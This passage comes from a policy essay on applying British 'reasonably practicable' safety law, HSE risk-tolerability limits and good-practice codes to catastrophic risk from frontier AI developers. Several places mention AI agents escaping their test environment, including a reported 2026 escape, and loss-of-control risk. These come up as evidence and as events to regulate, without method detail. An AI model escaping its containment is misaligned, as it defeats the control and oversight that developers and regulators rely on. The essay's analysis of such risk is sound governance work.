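Two larger companies, Courtaulds and Pretty Polly, could not rely on the code for as long, because by early 1983 they understood that noise below 90 decibels could damage some workers' hearing. The court therefore dated their breach from the start of 1985, five years before the date for average employers. Lord Mance had reservations because he thought the two companies had taken a more cautious view of the same facts without learning anything new.

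His objection matters for AI because a developer has a reason not to study its model's dangers if doing so gives it a heavier duty. The law partly removes that reason by also holding companies to what they ought to know. The judges in *Baker* accepted a test under which a prudent employer must keep "reasonably abreast" of developing knowledge. The court in *Edwards* likewise did not excuse the Coal Board for failing to think about the problem.

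Later in 2011 the Court of Appeal applied *Baker* to the 1974 Act in *R v Tangerine Confectionery*. New Law Journal's *Risky business* (2011) reports that a worker had died after being trapped in machinery for making jelly beans. Local Government Lawyer's *Controlled risks* explains that the judges treated foreseeability as relevant to whether a material risk exists. But the prosecution does not have to prove that the particular accident was foreseeable. The employer must also look beyond obvious dangers. If a sensible person would have seen that the machine was dangerous, it would be no defence that nobody had imagined this exact way of getting caught in it.

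### Is the British duty too lenient?

A 1989 European directive required employers to ensure their workers' safety in every aspect related to work, without the words "reasonably practicable". According to the trade union research institute ETUI-REHS, the British government had lobbied hard to keep those words in the directive and failed. Britain kept them in its own law, and the European Commission took Britain to the European Court of Justice.

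The court dismissed the case, *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-127/05), in 2007. Exall quotes the main passages. The Commission accepted that employers did not have to eliminate all risk and might sometimes need no preventive measures, but it argued that they should remain responsible if an accident happened anyway. The judges held that the Commission had not shown that the directive imposed liability without fault, or how the British clause, which concerned criminal liability, reduced the employer's general duty. Britain clearly won, but on fairly narrow grounds, because the court ruled on what the Commission had failed to prove.

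The same disagreement came up again when the EU drafted its AI Act. The Commission's 2021 proposal would have required providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that affect access to jobs or education, to reduce risks "as far as possible". *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) argues that this standard sounds stricter than ALARP but works worse.

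An international standard for medical devices had treated "as far as possible" much like "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which let manufacturers consider cost while giving safety extra weight. The European Commission objected in 2010. A revised European version then told manufacturers to reduce every risk as far as possible, with no room for economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices reported that they no longer knew where risk reduction should stop. Some consultants advised manufacturers to put their economic analysis in a separate document. In practice, manufacturers could demonstrate that they had done everything possible by showing that their measures were "state of the art", a vague term that seems to have meant something close to current good practice.

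Auditors have a strong reason to prefer SFAIRP to a ban on considering cost. Companies will consider cost under either rule, but a ban encourages them to hide their reasoning, whereas SFAIRP requires them to defend it.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which would have required risks to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable". They acknowledge the serious objection that commercial providers have an interest in resolving uncertainty in favour of lower costs. They therefore want regulators to give detailed guidance and the people affected to have a say.

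The final Act is a compromise. Providers of high-risk systems must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as "technically feasible", but only the risks that design, development or adequate technical information can reasonably mitigate. Unlike section 18 in Australia, these rules do not specify how to weigh cost. They are separate from the duty to "mitigate" risks from the most capable general-purpose models.

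### Comparison with negligence and strict liability

Algebra makes the differences clearer. Let B be the yearly cost of a precaution, P the amount by which it reduces the yearly probability of a disaster, and L the loss if the disaster happens. The precaution prevents an expected loss of PL a year. Let k be the ratio of B to PL that counts as grossly disproportionate, which must be greater than 1. Courts have not set a value for k, though regulators have suggested some.

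| Standard | When the law requires the precaution | Who must prove what | Can it apply before anyone is harmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence (Learned Hand formula) | When B is less than PL | The victim proves carelessness and causation | Generally no |
| SFAIRP under the 1974 Act | Unless B is greater than k × PL | The prosecutor proves a risk, then the company proves it could not reasonably do more | Yes |
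| Strict liability | It does not ask | The victim proves causation | Generally no |

The second filter has a B of $3 million and a PL of $2 million, so SFAIRP requires the filter if k is at least 1.5. Under strict liability, the developer may leave the filter out but must pay for any harm the model causes.

Some judges think negligence and SFAIRP are closer than the table suggests. Fraser and Bello y Villarino note that courts rarely do this arithmetic in negligence cases, and mostly try to avoid obvious disproportion in either direction. In *Baker*, Lord Mance said that the factors relevant to reasonable practicability must "very largely reflect" those relevant to ordinary care. Lord Dyson identified two clear ways in which the older statutory duty in that case differs from negligence: the employer bears the burden of proof, and a breach is a crime. Those differences would remain even if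 a court set k close to 1.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for American states, argues for strict liability. It would declare the development and release of frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity, a common-law category that has covered activities such as storing explosives in towns. Its main reason is that reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk. If a careful developer's model still kills hundreds of people, the bill would make the developer bear the losses rather than the victims.

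The bill would cover harms such as 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. A developer could not defend itself by saying that the model had acted autonomously, or use contracts to pass the cost to its customers. Victims would not have to show which safeguard the developer should have added, an argument they would probably lose to the company's experts.

In theory, strict liability also encourages sensible precautions. A company that expects to pay for every disaster will buy any safeguard that costs less than PL, the probability of the disaster times the loss it would cause. But no company can pay more than it has, which weakens this incentive for the largest disasters. Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* calls this the judgment-proof problem and cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.

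Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million a year and reduces the yearly chance of a $16 trillion loss by one in 100,000. It prevents an expected loss of $160 million a year, so it is well worth buying. But a developer worth $500 billion can lose only $500 billion, so the safeguard saves the developer an expected $5 million a year, and it would rationally leave the safeguard out. Friedman proposes making the other frontier companies cover whatever the responsible one can't pay, with riskier companies paying a larger share. They would then have a reason to watch each other. This would help, although the losses from a catastrophe could still exceed what the whole industry could pay.

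Negligence law has the same limit, but it already applies to developers. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes several advantages of tort law, which lets people sue for harm. Courts can judge new technology case by case, without waiting for a regulator to update its rules. Companies may find it harder to influence many courts than a single agency. Because following regulations does not usually guarantee a defence, tort law can also push developers to do more than the regulations require.

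They still conclude that a government forced to choose should probably choose regulation. A victim may be unable to trace the harm to a particular model, judges sometimes limit liability for enormous losses, and cases can take years. I have nothing to add to that list on compensation, but the British duty's clearest advantage is in prevention.

A regulator can enforce the duty while the safeguard is still missing, and can count the full $160 million rather than only the $5 million that matters to the company.

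### How a court might judge catastrophic AI risk

Developers would find it hard to argue that nobody could foresee the main catastrophic risks, because their own safety frameworks discuss biological weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control. Van der Merwe and colleagues similarly argue that, under American negligence law, expert warnings and the companies' own acknowledgement of the danger tend to make serious misuse foreseeable. They also caution that foreseeability is a flexible idea, and that some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability for plainly foreseeable misuse.

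A developer would have a weak argument under *Austin Rover* that it could not have expected a terrorist to get around its safeguards if it had tested the model against exactly such attempts. It might also cite *Marshall*, where Lord Tucker said that a secure mine roof must withstand the known geological hazards of mining but need not withstand an earthquake or an atom bomb. But misuse and loss of control look much more like known hazards of building frontier models than like earthquakes.

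If, however, a model caused harm through a mechanism that no researcher had described and no test could detect, the developer could compare it to slickenside. The court would then have to establish what people knew at the time, and asbestos cases show how it might do this. The trial judges in *White & Ors v SSHSC and Cuthbert v Taylor Woodrow*, which reached the Court of Appeal in 2024, used the historical literature on asbestos to decide what an employer should have foreseen. The law firm Cooley (2018) describes an earlier asbestos case in which the court refused to treat a government guidance document as the whole standard and looked at what a reasonable company would have known. For AI, evidence of what was known would include published research and the developer's internal test results.

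The reversed burden would matter most when experts disagree about probability. Suppose the $3 million filter guards against a $10 billion catastrophe. One expert thinks it reduces the yearly chance by one in 100,000, which makes it worth $100,000 a year. Another thinks the reduction is one in 1,000, which makes it worth $10 million. On the first estimate, the cost is thirty times the benefit, and the developer can probably refuse to install the filter. On the second, the benefit is more than three times the cost. If the court can't decide between them, the developer loses, because it has to prove its case.

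Some people will think this unfair, because one justification for section 40 is that the defendant knows the relevant facts, and here the developer knows only some of them. It knows what its safeguards cost and how its model performed in tests, but nobody can estimate the probability of a catastrophe with much confidence. Still, someone has to bear the consequences of that uncertainty, and the company that chose to build the model seems a better candidate than the public.

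Prosecutors face a larger obstacle earlier in the trial, before the burden of proof moves to the developer. In *Chargot*, Lord Hope said that an injury at work is itself evidence of a breach. When nobody has been injured, prosecutors must identify the particular risk and prove how the company breached its duty, and can't simply assert that a dangerous state of affairs existed. This more demanding rule applies to a catastrophic AI risk that has never materialised, so prosecutors would need good evidence from inside the company.

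Prosecutors could still win such a case. In *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993), the Court of Appeal upheld a conviction over legionella bacteria in the museum's cooling system, although prosecutors had not shown that anyone outside had breathed them in. The court held that a possibility of danger was enough. Legionella had already killed people elsewhere, so the jury knew the danger was real, but no AI model has caused mass deaths. The best evidence against an AI developer would probably be narrower, such as a test in which a model gave useful help with a pathogen, or the agents' escape from OpenAI's test environment in summer 2026.

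The jury would then have to decide whether the risk was material, meaning more than trivial or fanciful. In *EGS*, the Court of Appeal called this "pre-eminently a jury question". Two juries, or two auditors, could easily disagree about the same model. Parliament could avoid much of this disagreement by declaring certain risks material for any model above a stated capability threshold. Prosecutors would then have to prove only that the model had crossed the threshold and that the developer's work exposed people to the listed risk. The developer would have to explain why it had not done more.

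## Upper and lower limits on tolerable risk

A company can meet the SFAIRP duty and still leave a lot of risk, because the duty only compares precautions with risks. British regulators also use upper limits on risk. The main source for these limits is HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001).

### The three regions

HSE first published its approach for nuclear power stations in 1988 and later extended it to workplace hazards generally. The approach sorts risks into three regions.

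A risk in the unacceptable region is too high whatever the benefits. The company must reduce it or give up the activity, unless there are exceptional reasons to carry on. Risks in the tolerable region, the next one down, are ones people put up with in return for benefits such as jobs or electricity, but they expect the company to assess the risk properly, keep it as low as reasonably practicable and review it from time to time. Risks in the broadly acceptable region, at the bottom, are about as small as the ones people ignore in daily life. HSE does not usually ask for further action there, but the legal duty still applies, so a company must still take a cheap precaution that would help.

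A risk is "tolerable" here if society as a whole is willing to live with it, even if some of the people exposed to it would not agree to it.

HSE built the framework from three simpler rules that regulators already used. One gives everybody a right to a minimum level of protection, but on its own it often leads to decisions based on unrealistic worst cases. Another compares costs with benefits, but it sets no upper limit on risk. The third requires state-of-the-art controls, even if that means furniture makers must keep their workshops as clean as a medicines factory. In the combined framework, the right to protection sets the upper limit, and decisions below it rest mainly on comparing costs with benefits.

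### The figures

| Boundary | Yearly chance | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit for a worker's individual risk | 1 in 1,000 | Death of a worker, for any substantial category of workers over a large part of a working life |
| Upper limit for a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | Death of a person who has the risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society" |
| Top of the broadly acceptable region | 1 in a million | Death of a worker or a member of the public |
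| Upper limit for societal risk | 1 in 5,000 | An accident that kills 50 or more people, from a single major industrial activity |

HSE describes these as guidelines to interpret with common sense, and admits that the upper limits for individuals "rarely bite". In 1999–2000 mining and quarrying killed about one worker in 14,600, far below the limit of one in 1,000. Public concern often matters more than the level of individual risk. Gas killed about one person in 1.5 million a year, within the broadly acceptable region, but HSE still took firm action because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and endangering their tenants.

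*Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, points out that HSE wrote the document to explain its own decisions rather than to instruct companies, although industry uses it widely. In June 2025 HSE said it was republishing the framework as web pages, with "no intent to change the principles".

### Why individual limits fail for a global catastrophe

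If a model had a one in a million chance each year of killing everyone on Earth, each person's annual risk from it would be one in a million, which HSE would treat as the edge of broadly acceptable. But in a world of 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths would be 8,000 a year. At the upper limit for the public, one in 10,000, it would be 800,000 a year. A regulator is very unlikely to knowingly approve either, so a limit on catastrophic AI risk has to be a limit on societal risk.

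HSE based its limit for societal risk on the risk at Canvey Island, on the Thames, where industrial installations stood close to people's homes. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and ministers decided that after some improvements the risk was just tolerable.

Regulators use an FN-curve to compare risks of this kind. The horizontal axis shows the number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. The curve slopes downwards because accidents that kill at least 1,000 people cannot be more frequent than accidents that kill at least 50. A regulator can draw a limit on the same graph, and any part of the curve above the limit is intolerable.

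The slope of the limit determines how much rarer a deadlier accident must be. If the tolerable frequency is inversely proportional to the number of deaths, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. If it is inversely proportional to the square of that number, the accident must be a hundred times rarer, which reflects a stronger aversion to large disasters.

HSE gives no limit for a million deaths, but its figure for 50 deaths can be extended to give a limit F for N deaths: F = (1/5,000) × (50/N)^a, where a is 1 for a proportional limit and 2 for a squared one. The results below are illustrative, not HSE criteria.

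| Deaths | Proportional limit (a = 1) | Squared limit (a = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 2 million a year |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million a year | 1 in 2 trillion a year |

For an accident that kills a million people, the choice of slope changes the limit by a factor of 20,000. Existing practice doesn't settle which slope to use. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. The yearly chance treated as unacceptable is one in 10,000 under Britain's limit for transporting dangerous substances and one in a billion under a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels.

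The limit also depends on which existing standard it is scaled up from. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* starts from British policy on radioactive waste, which limits the yearly chance of killing about five people to one in a million. The paper concludes that the yearly risk of killing everyone should be far below one in a million billion. Scaling HSE's figure in proportion to world population gives a limit of about one in 800 billion, which is more than a thousand times higher.

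### From one industrial site to a worldwide technology

HSE warns that its societal criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations, and may not suit even dam failures or crushes in sports stadiums. AI differs even more from those installations. The million-death figure extrapolates by a factor of 20,000 from a judgment about 50 deaths. The ministers who accepted the Canvey risk answered to the people who lived there, whereas a model trained in California could kill people in countries that had no say in its release. A very useful model might justify a looser limit than a chemical plant, but the risk of a catastrophe from which the world could not recover would justify a stricter one.

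It is also unclear whether a limit for AI should apply to each model, each company or the whole industry, and a law would need to specify this. HSE's criterion applies to everything one company does on a site, or to a whole pipeline or railway line. If ten AI developers each ran ten models, and every model carried a one in 100 million yearly chance of a million deaths, the chance across the industry would be about one in a million. American rocket launch regulators faced a smaller version of this problem. They used to limit the risk from each of three hazards (debris, toxic gas and blast) to 30 in a million, then replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together.

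HSE generally advises against new housing near a chemical plant if the individual risk there exceeds 10 in a million a year, a tenth of the upper limit for the public. It is stricter about new housing because refusing permission costs much less than altering homes and plants that already exist. Similarly, an AI developer can usually delay a release more cheaply than it can withdraw a model that many businesses already rely on, which is a good reason to apply the limit before release.

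### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Developers mostly rely on capability thresholds rather than numerical limits on risk. For biological weapons, a capability threshold might be the ability to guide a novice through making a known pathogen. A risk threshold would limit the yearly chance that someone uses the model to kill a given number of people.

Koessler and colleagues think that risk thresholds are better in principle, because ability is only one ingredient of risk. The danger also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are and how well society can defend itself. But testing what a model can do is much easier than estimating how many people it will kill. They therefore recommended a combination:

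1. The company or regulator decides how much risk is acceptable.
2. It maps the steps by which a model's abilities could lead to harm, and estimates the level of ability at which the risk would become too high without more safeguards.
3. It makes that level the capability threshold and relies mainly on it for decisions about release.

Setting a risk threshold first commits the company in advance. A company that estimates the risk before deciding what is acceptable will be tempted to accept whatever it finds. However, a fixed limit also tempts the company to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or require separate assessors for each stage of an attack, so that no single person can easily skew the overall estimate.

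In 2024, companies did not appear to have clear risk thresholds, and developers have made limited progress since then. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer at 4% for setting a risk tolerance. The developer's framework promised to bring risk to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level but didn't define either word. The paper points out that the developer will operate with some tolerance anyway, so it might as well state it.

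### What the EU Code asks for

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code of Practice on systemic risk, takes a similar approach but makes the risk threshold optional. For the main systemic risks, a developer defines measurable tiers based on what models can do, and may add estimates of risk. At least one tier must be beyond anything the model has reached. The developer must then justify how its tiers keep each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable.

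The developer must also leave a safety margin. If its tests put a model just below a dangerous tier, the margin has to allow for the possibility that the model improves after the test, that the test missed some of its abilities, or that users get around the safeguards. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer must add safeguards and reassess before going ahead. It also sends the EU's AI Office a report that explains why the risk is acceptable and what would invalidate that explanation.

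An auditor could use that report to compare the test results with the tier, ask how the developer chose its margin, and check whether any of the listed conditions had occurred. But because the developer picks the tiers, it could set them dangerously high and still pass much of the audit.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that developers still mainly use capability thresholds and often leave out safety margins. It describes the acceptance of overall risk as "underdeveloped". Developers tend to judge each risk separately, and rarely explain how to combine the results or whether one unacceptable risk should rule out the whole model. This is a serious gap for setting an upper limit. If a model carried five separate risks of a million deaths, each at half the limit, its total risk would be two and a half times the limit.

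Ziosi and colleagues also criticise the widespread use of marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a baseline. Developers choose different baselines, including their competitors' models. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release can look acceptable while the total risk keeps rising. An absolute limit like HSE's would show when the total was too high, provided someone added up the risks.

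### Can anyone measure compliance with a limit?

Many people doubt that a numerical limit is worth having when nobody can measure the risk. Koessler and colleagues call this the key argument against risk thresholds. The risk is hard to measure because there are few past incidents to learn from and researchers don't understand well why models fail. The relevant information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might misuse them.

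Nuclear practice supports this doubt. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear safety regulator, has a societal risk target for accidents that could kill 100 or more people. But ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) acknowledges that rare and severe accidents can be very difficult to quantify precisely. For security decisions, ONR makes a qualitative judgment about threats, weak points and consequences instead of using its risk framework, because an "intelligent adversary" acts deliberately and is hard to describe with probabilities. Biological and cyber misuse of AI also involve such an adversary, so ONR's approach to security may be a better model for them than its approach to accidents.

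Even so, a limit can sometimes settle a case despite enormous uncertainty. If one expert puts the yearly chance of a million deaths at one in 1,000 and another at one in a million, both estimates far exceed a limit of one in 100 million. The auditor can fail the model without deciding who is right. But no developer could show that it met such a strict limit, so in practice the limit would ban any model for which experts took the danger seriously. A looser limit of one in 100,000 would fall between the two estimates, so the auditor could not reach a decision without choosing between them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests using subjective probabilities where experts disagree, which would make the uncertainty explicit but would not remove it.

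A more promising option is to limit events that come before a catastrophe. In the United States, a nuclear reactor design must show that core damage is expected less than once in 10,000 years, according to *Affirmative safety* (2024). Core damage may not kill anyone, but it can lead to accidents that do. An AI regulator could similarly limit events that an auditor can count, such as a developer's agents escaping their test environment or testers getting past the safeguards on biological weapons. Koessler and colleagues caution that such events are usually easier to estimate than deaths, but that it is even harder to decide how many of them to allow.

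### Should the limit come before the weighing of cost?

The best argument for an upper limit is that, without one, the duty could permit very large risks. Suppose a developer has installed every reasonably practicable safeguard, and its model still has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing a million people. Abandoning the model would remove the risk, but the developer could argue that the lost business would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. If a court agreed, the developer would have met its duty while running a risk 100,000 times the proportional limit calculated earlier.

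Without a limit, it is also hard to know what a safety assessment is supposed to show. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI safety work in general has failed to establish the risk thresholds that assurances should be judged against.

The main objection to a fixed upper limit is that it might block a model whose benefits were worth the risk. HSE's framework already allows for exceptional cases, and a government could set a higher limit for a technology with unusually large benefits, but it should do so before it sees a particular company's risk estimate. I think the case for an upper limit is strong even if the limit is accurate only to a factor of ten, because the duty to weigh costs does not itself cap the risk.

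### Banning some systems outright

Some campaigners want Parliament to ban the most dangerous systems without setting a probability threshold. This is consistent with HSE's reasoning, since HSE accepts that society may regard a risk as unacceptable because the consequences are "too extreme, however small the likelihood".

The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted for the UK by the campaign group ControlAI, would ban artificial superintelligence. The bill defines this as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Anyone who intentionally developed such a system could face life in prison. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. Intending the work to produce benefits would not be a defence, nor would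 a company's compliance with a voluntary safety code.

There is good reason to treat these systems differently from a chemical plant. Regulators can close a plant if they have underestimated its risk, but if they make the same mistake about an AI system that can overpower the authorities, there might be no one able to correct it.

The draft's weak point is its definition of superintelligence, because nobody could safely test whether a finished system met it. The draft therefore also covers "precursor" skills, such as hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing weapons without meaningful human direction. Work designed to materially improve one of these skills would count as helping to develop superintelligence, and so could be a crime. The draft also bans work towards AI systems that carry out AI research with little human control.

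Auditors can test for hacking ability much more easily than for superintelligence. But they would have to decide whether an improvement was "material", which the draft leaves to expert judgment, so two auditors could disagree. The ban could also prohibit valuable work. A security company might commit an offence by training a model to break into computer systems autonomously, even if the purpose was to help its clients fix security flaws.

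A ban and a duty to reduce risk can operate together. Under ControlAI's draft, ministers would also prescribe precautions for developers, and the burden of those precautions would have to be proportionate to the risk. This somewhat resembles HSE's framework, with a prohibition at the top and proportionate measures below it.

### Who should set the limit

Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, compared nuclear power, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals, and found that government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk while companies must show that they meet it. In AI, companies mostly do both. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set this level. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) calls for the public to deliberate on acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI, and for standards bodies to then turn the results into technical requirements.

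In Britain, a nuclear taskforce led by John Fingleton recommended that the government, rather than individual regulators, define the national standard for tolerable risk, as NEI Magazine reported. Fingleton (2025), in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, partly blamed high costs and delays on a system that makes people too cautious by punishing failure. In March 2026 the government promised an independent expert panel to review how the nuclear sector interprets the tolerability framework, according to Parallel Parliament's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2026). With AI, the worry is mostly that developers will tolerate too much risk because they profit from their models. In both cases, it makes sense for the limit to be chosen by someone other than the regulators or developers who apply it.

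The work could be divided as it was in the Canvey decision, where specialists estimated the risk, Parliament discussed it and ministers decided what was tolerable. For AI, ministers could set the upper limit on catastrophic harm, with Parliament's approval. A regulator with technical staff could translate that limit into capability thresholds and maximum rates for events such as escapes, and revise them as the evidence improved. Developers would supply the test results and incident records, and auditors would check them against thresholds set by the regulator rather than by the developers.

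## Established good practice as the minimum

British companies whose risks fall below the upper limit rarely have to calculate anything. They can usually meet their duty by adopting the precautions that HSE already recognises for their kind of hazard.

Cutting engineered stone for kitchen worktops is a recent example. It releases silica dust, which can cause silicosis, an irreversible lung disease. On 12 May 2026, HSE announced inspections across the country and new guidance telling workshops to avoid cutting the stone dry (HSE, 2026). A company must either follow the guidance or show that it does something at least as effective, so an inspector who sees dry cutting doesn't have to estimate how many workers will fall ill.

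### What counts, and who decides

HSE uses the term "good practice" for standards that it has "judged and recognised" as satisfying the law when a company applies them properly to a relevant case. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) lists the main sources:

- approved codes of practice, which carry special weight in court
- guidance from HSE and other government departments
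- standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO)
- guidance that a trade federation or professional institution has agreed for its industry.

An unwritten practice can also count as good practice if it is well defined and established in an industry. HSE distinguishes good practice from "best practice", which usually means a standard above the legal minimum.

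HSE decides what is good practice after discussing it with employers, trade associations, unions, other departments, safety professionals and suppliers. It prefers practices that remove a hazard or control it with equipment over those that rely on people following procedures. By that measure, a filter that blocks questions about making pathogens is better than terms of use that forbid them. A practice must also have a clear scope, so that a company can tell whether it applies.

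The system for setting limits on hazardous chemicals in workplace air shows how the discussion can work. As HSE described it in 2001, one group considered the scientific evidence on a substance, and for the most dangerous substances a second group weighed health against the cost of reducing exposure. Both groups included employers, employees and scientists, and the public could comment on the proposed limit. An AI regulator could divide the work similarly, with one panel judging how well a safeguard resists attack and another judging whether every developer should have to pay for it.

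### What an approved code does in court

Sections 16 and 17 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* govern approved codes. HSE can approve all or part of a code, whether it or someone else wrote it. It must first consult other bodies and get the consent of the Secretary of State, the responsible minister. The same rules apply when it revises a code or withdraws its approval.

Suppose an approved code for AI required developers to have outside experts attack a model's safeguards for two weeks before release. Skipping this test would not in itself be an offence. But if prosecutors charged a developer with breaching its general duty, they could show the court the code and prove that the developer had not followed it. The court would then treat the point covered by the code as proved, unless the developer satisfied the court that it had complied with the duty in some other way, perhaps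 by showing that its own staff had run a longer and tougher test.

A developer that followed the code would have done enough to meet its duty on the matters the code covered. This protection gives companies a reason to want a code, and the code gives auditors a definite list to check. Guidance and technical standards do not have the same status in court, but inspectors still expect companies to follow them or do as well by other means.

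### When following good practice is not enough

HSE warns that a company may have to do more than follow established good practice when a hazard could kill many people at once, particularly if that practice does not fully cover the company's circumstances. The company must review its accident scenarios, identify and follow the relevant good practice, and then ask what else would reduce the risk. It must adopt any further measure that is reasonably practicable.

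HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a withdrawn instruction on major chemical sites, used three regions of risk to decide when following good practice was enough. Operators could rely on up-to-date codes and standards if their site was in the broadly acceptable region, but in the tolerable region they also had to make a case based on the site's own circumstances. Frontier AI developers would almost certainly have to make a similar case for catastrophic risk, so following a code would be only the minimum.

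Where good practice applies, however, HSE does not normally accept a lower standard of protection than current good practice provides. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, another withdrawn instruction, said that inspectors could not accept a less protective option on the grounds that it was significantly cheaper, because whoever established the good practice would already have considered cost and feasibility. The standard also applies when the danger is brief. If good practice calls for a guard on a machine, the guard must be there however briefly the machine runs. Similarly, a developer would need its filter in place even for a two-week preview of a new model.

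The HSE rule most useful for AI is about uncertainty. When the consequences could be severe, HSE gives more weight to sound engineering and operating practice than to arguments about the probability of failure. The two experts in the court example gave estimates of the filter's value that differed by a factor of a hundred. If a regulator had recognised the filter as good practice, a developer could not justify leaving it out by hiring the expert with the lower estimate.

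Good practice can also go out of date as technology improves or people learn more about a hazard. HSE's guidelines for inspectors date from 2001, with minor updates in 2003, and HSE is reviewing them.

### Old plant and released models

A new plant should meet current good practice. The owner of an existing plant must compare it with the current standard and make whatever improvements are reasonably practicable. Replacing a large piece of equipment might cost far too much for the risk it would remove, but the owner may still have to make a partial upgrade or find an alternative.

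Many sites rely on safety systems installed before IEC 61508, an international standard for such systems, was published. The 61508 Association's *Legacy Systems Basic Principles for Safety* (2009) treats the owners of these older systems as still responsible for reducing risk to as low as is reasonably practicable.

AI developers would face this problem whenever a code improved. Suppose a new code requires a better filter while a developer still offers a two-year-old model on its own servers. The developer can often put the filter between users and the old model without retraining it, which is much easier than rebuilding part of a refinery. The filter may not be worth adding if the old model is too weak to help anyone make a weapon. But if the old model is nearly as capable as the developer's new one, leaving it without the filter would give attackers an easy way around the new model's safeguards.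 A developer that cannot afford the upgrade can also withdraw the old model.

None of this works once a developer has let the public download a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The developer cannot add a filter to copies that other people control, or otherwise bring them up to standard later, so an auditor should be stricter before such a release.

### What developers already promise

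The obvious source of good practice for frontier AI is the companies' own safety policies. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research group that tests AI models and first proposed such policies, compared the twelve that companies had published.

| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse of released models | 12 |
| Oversight of whether the company follows its policy | 12 |
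| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security against theft of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| When and how often to test models | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that try to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

The policies differ more than the table suggests, although their overlap looks like the beginning of an industry standard. For biological weapons, OpenAI's threshold is meaningful help to novices compared with the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind's is additional severe harm compared with a world without generative AI. The threats that METR lists for Cohere's policy include malware and discriminatory outputs but not biological weapons. An inspector would have to choose between these policies before applying a common standard.

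*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same number of policies in much more detail. It used 65 weighted criteria covering how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk, and gave a score, supporting quotations and reasons for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion. The criteria come from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which draws on industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

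Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best score any developer achieved on each criterion would reach 51%. Its lead over the median developer would be widest in governance, where it would score 75% compared with 20%. The best existing commitments would earn only 28% for analysing and evaluating risk.

These scores measure what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do. They record whether a commitment exists rather than how good it is, and the scoring involves judgment. The criteria set a high bar for a young industry, so a low score does not show that a company is unusually careless. The wording of the commitments is a bigger problem for an auditor, because no outsider could prove that a company broke a promise to consider something. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such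 as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development.

Specific promises are easier to check. In 2024, Anthropic found that it had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline in its policy, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that this would avoid rushed tests. The explanation is reasonable, but the episode also shows how easily a company can relax a rule it wrote for itself.

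Expert opinion offers some further support. Stelling and colleagues report that many of their criteria include practices that experts broadly backed in a survey published by Jonas Schuett and others in 2023. This agreement would be useful to a regulator that works by consensus. But experts can agree that companies should do something without knowing how much it reduces the risk, so a survey of opinion is weaker evidence than a test of the safeguard itself.

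International standards help mostly with management. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems, including how it assesses risk. It does not specify how well a filter must resist attack or which abilities make a model too dangerous to release.

### Could developers lower the standard together?

The main objection to relying on good practice is that a handful of companies would set their own legal standard. If each one checked only whether it was as careful as its rivals, they could all become less careful and still comply. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could have this effect.

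Events in 2026 strengthened the objection. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place. On 24 February, Anthropic (2026) announced a complete rewrite of the policy, which removed the promise to pause.

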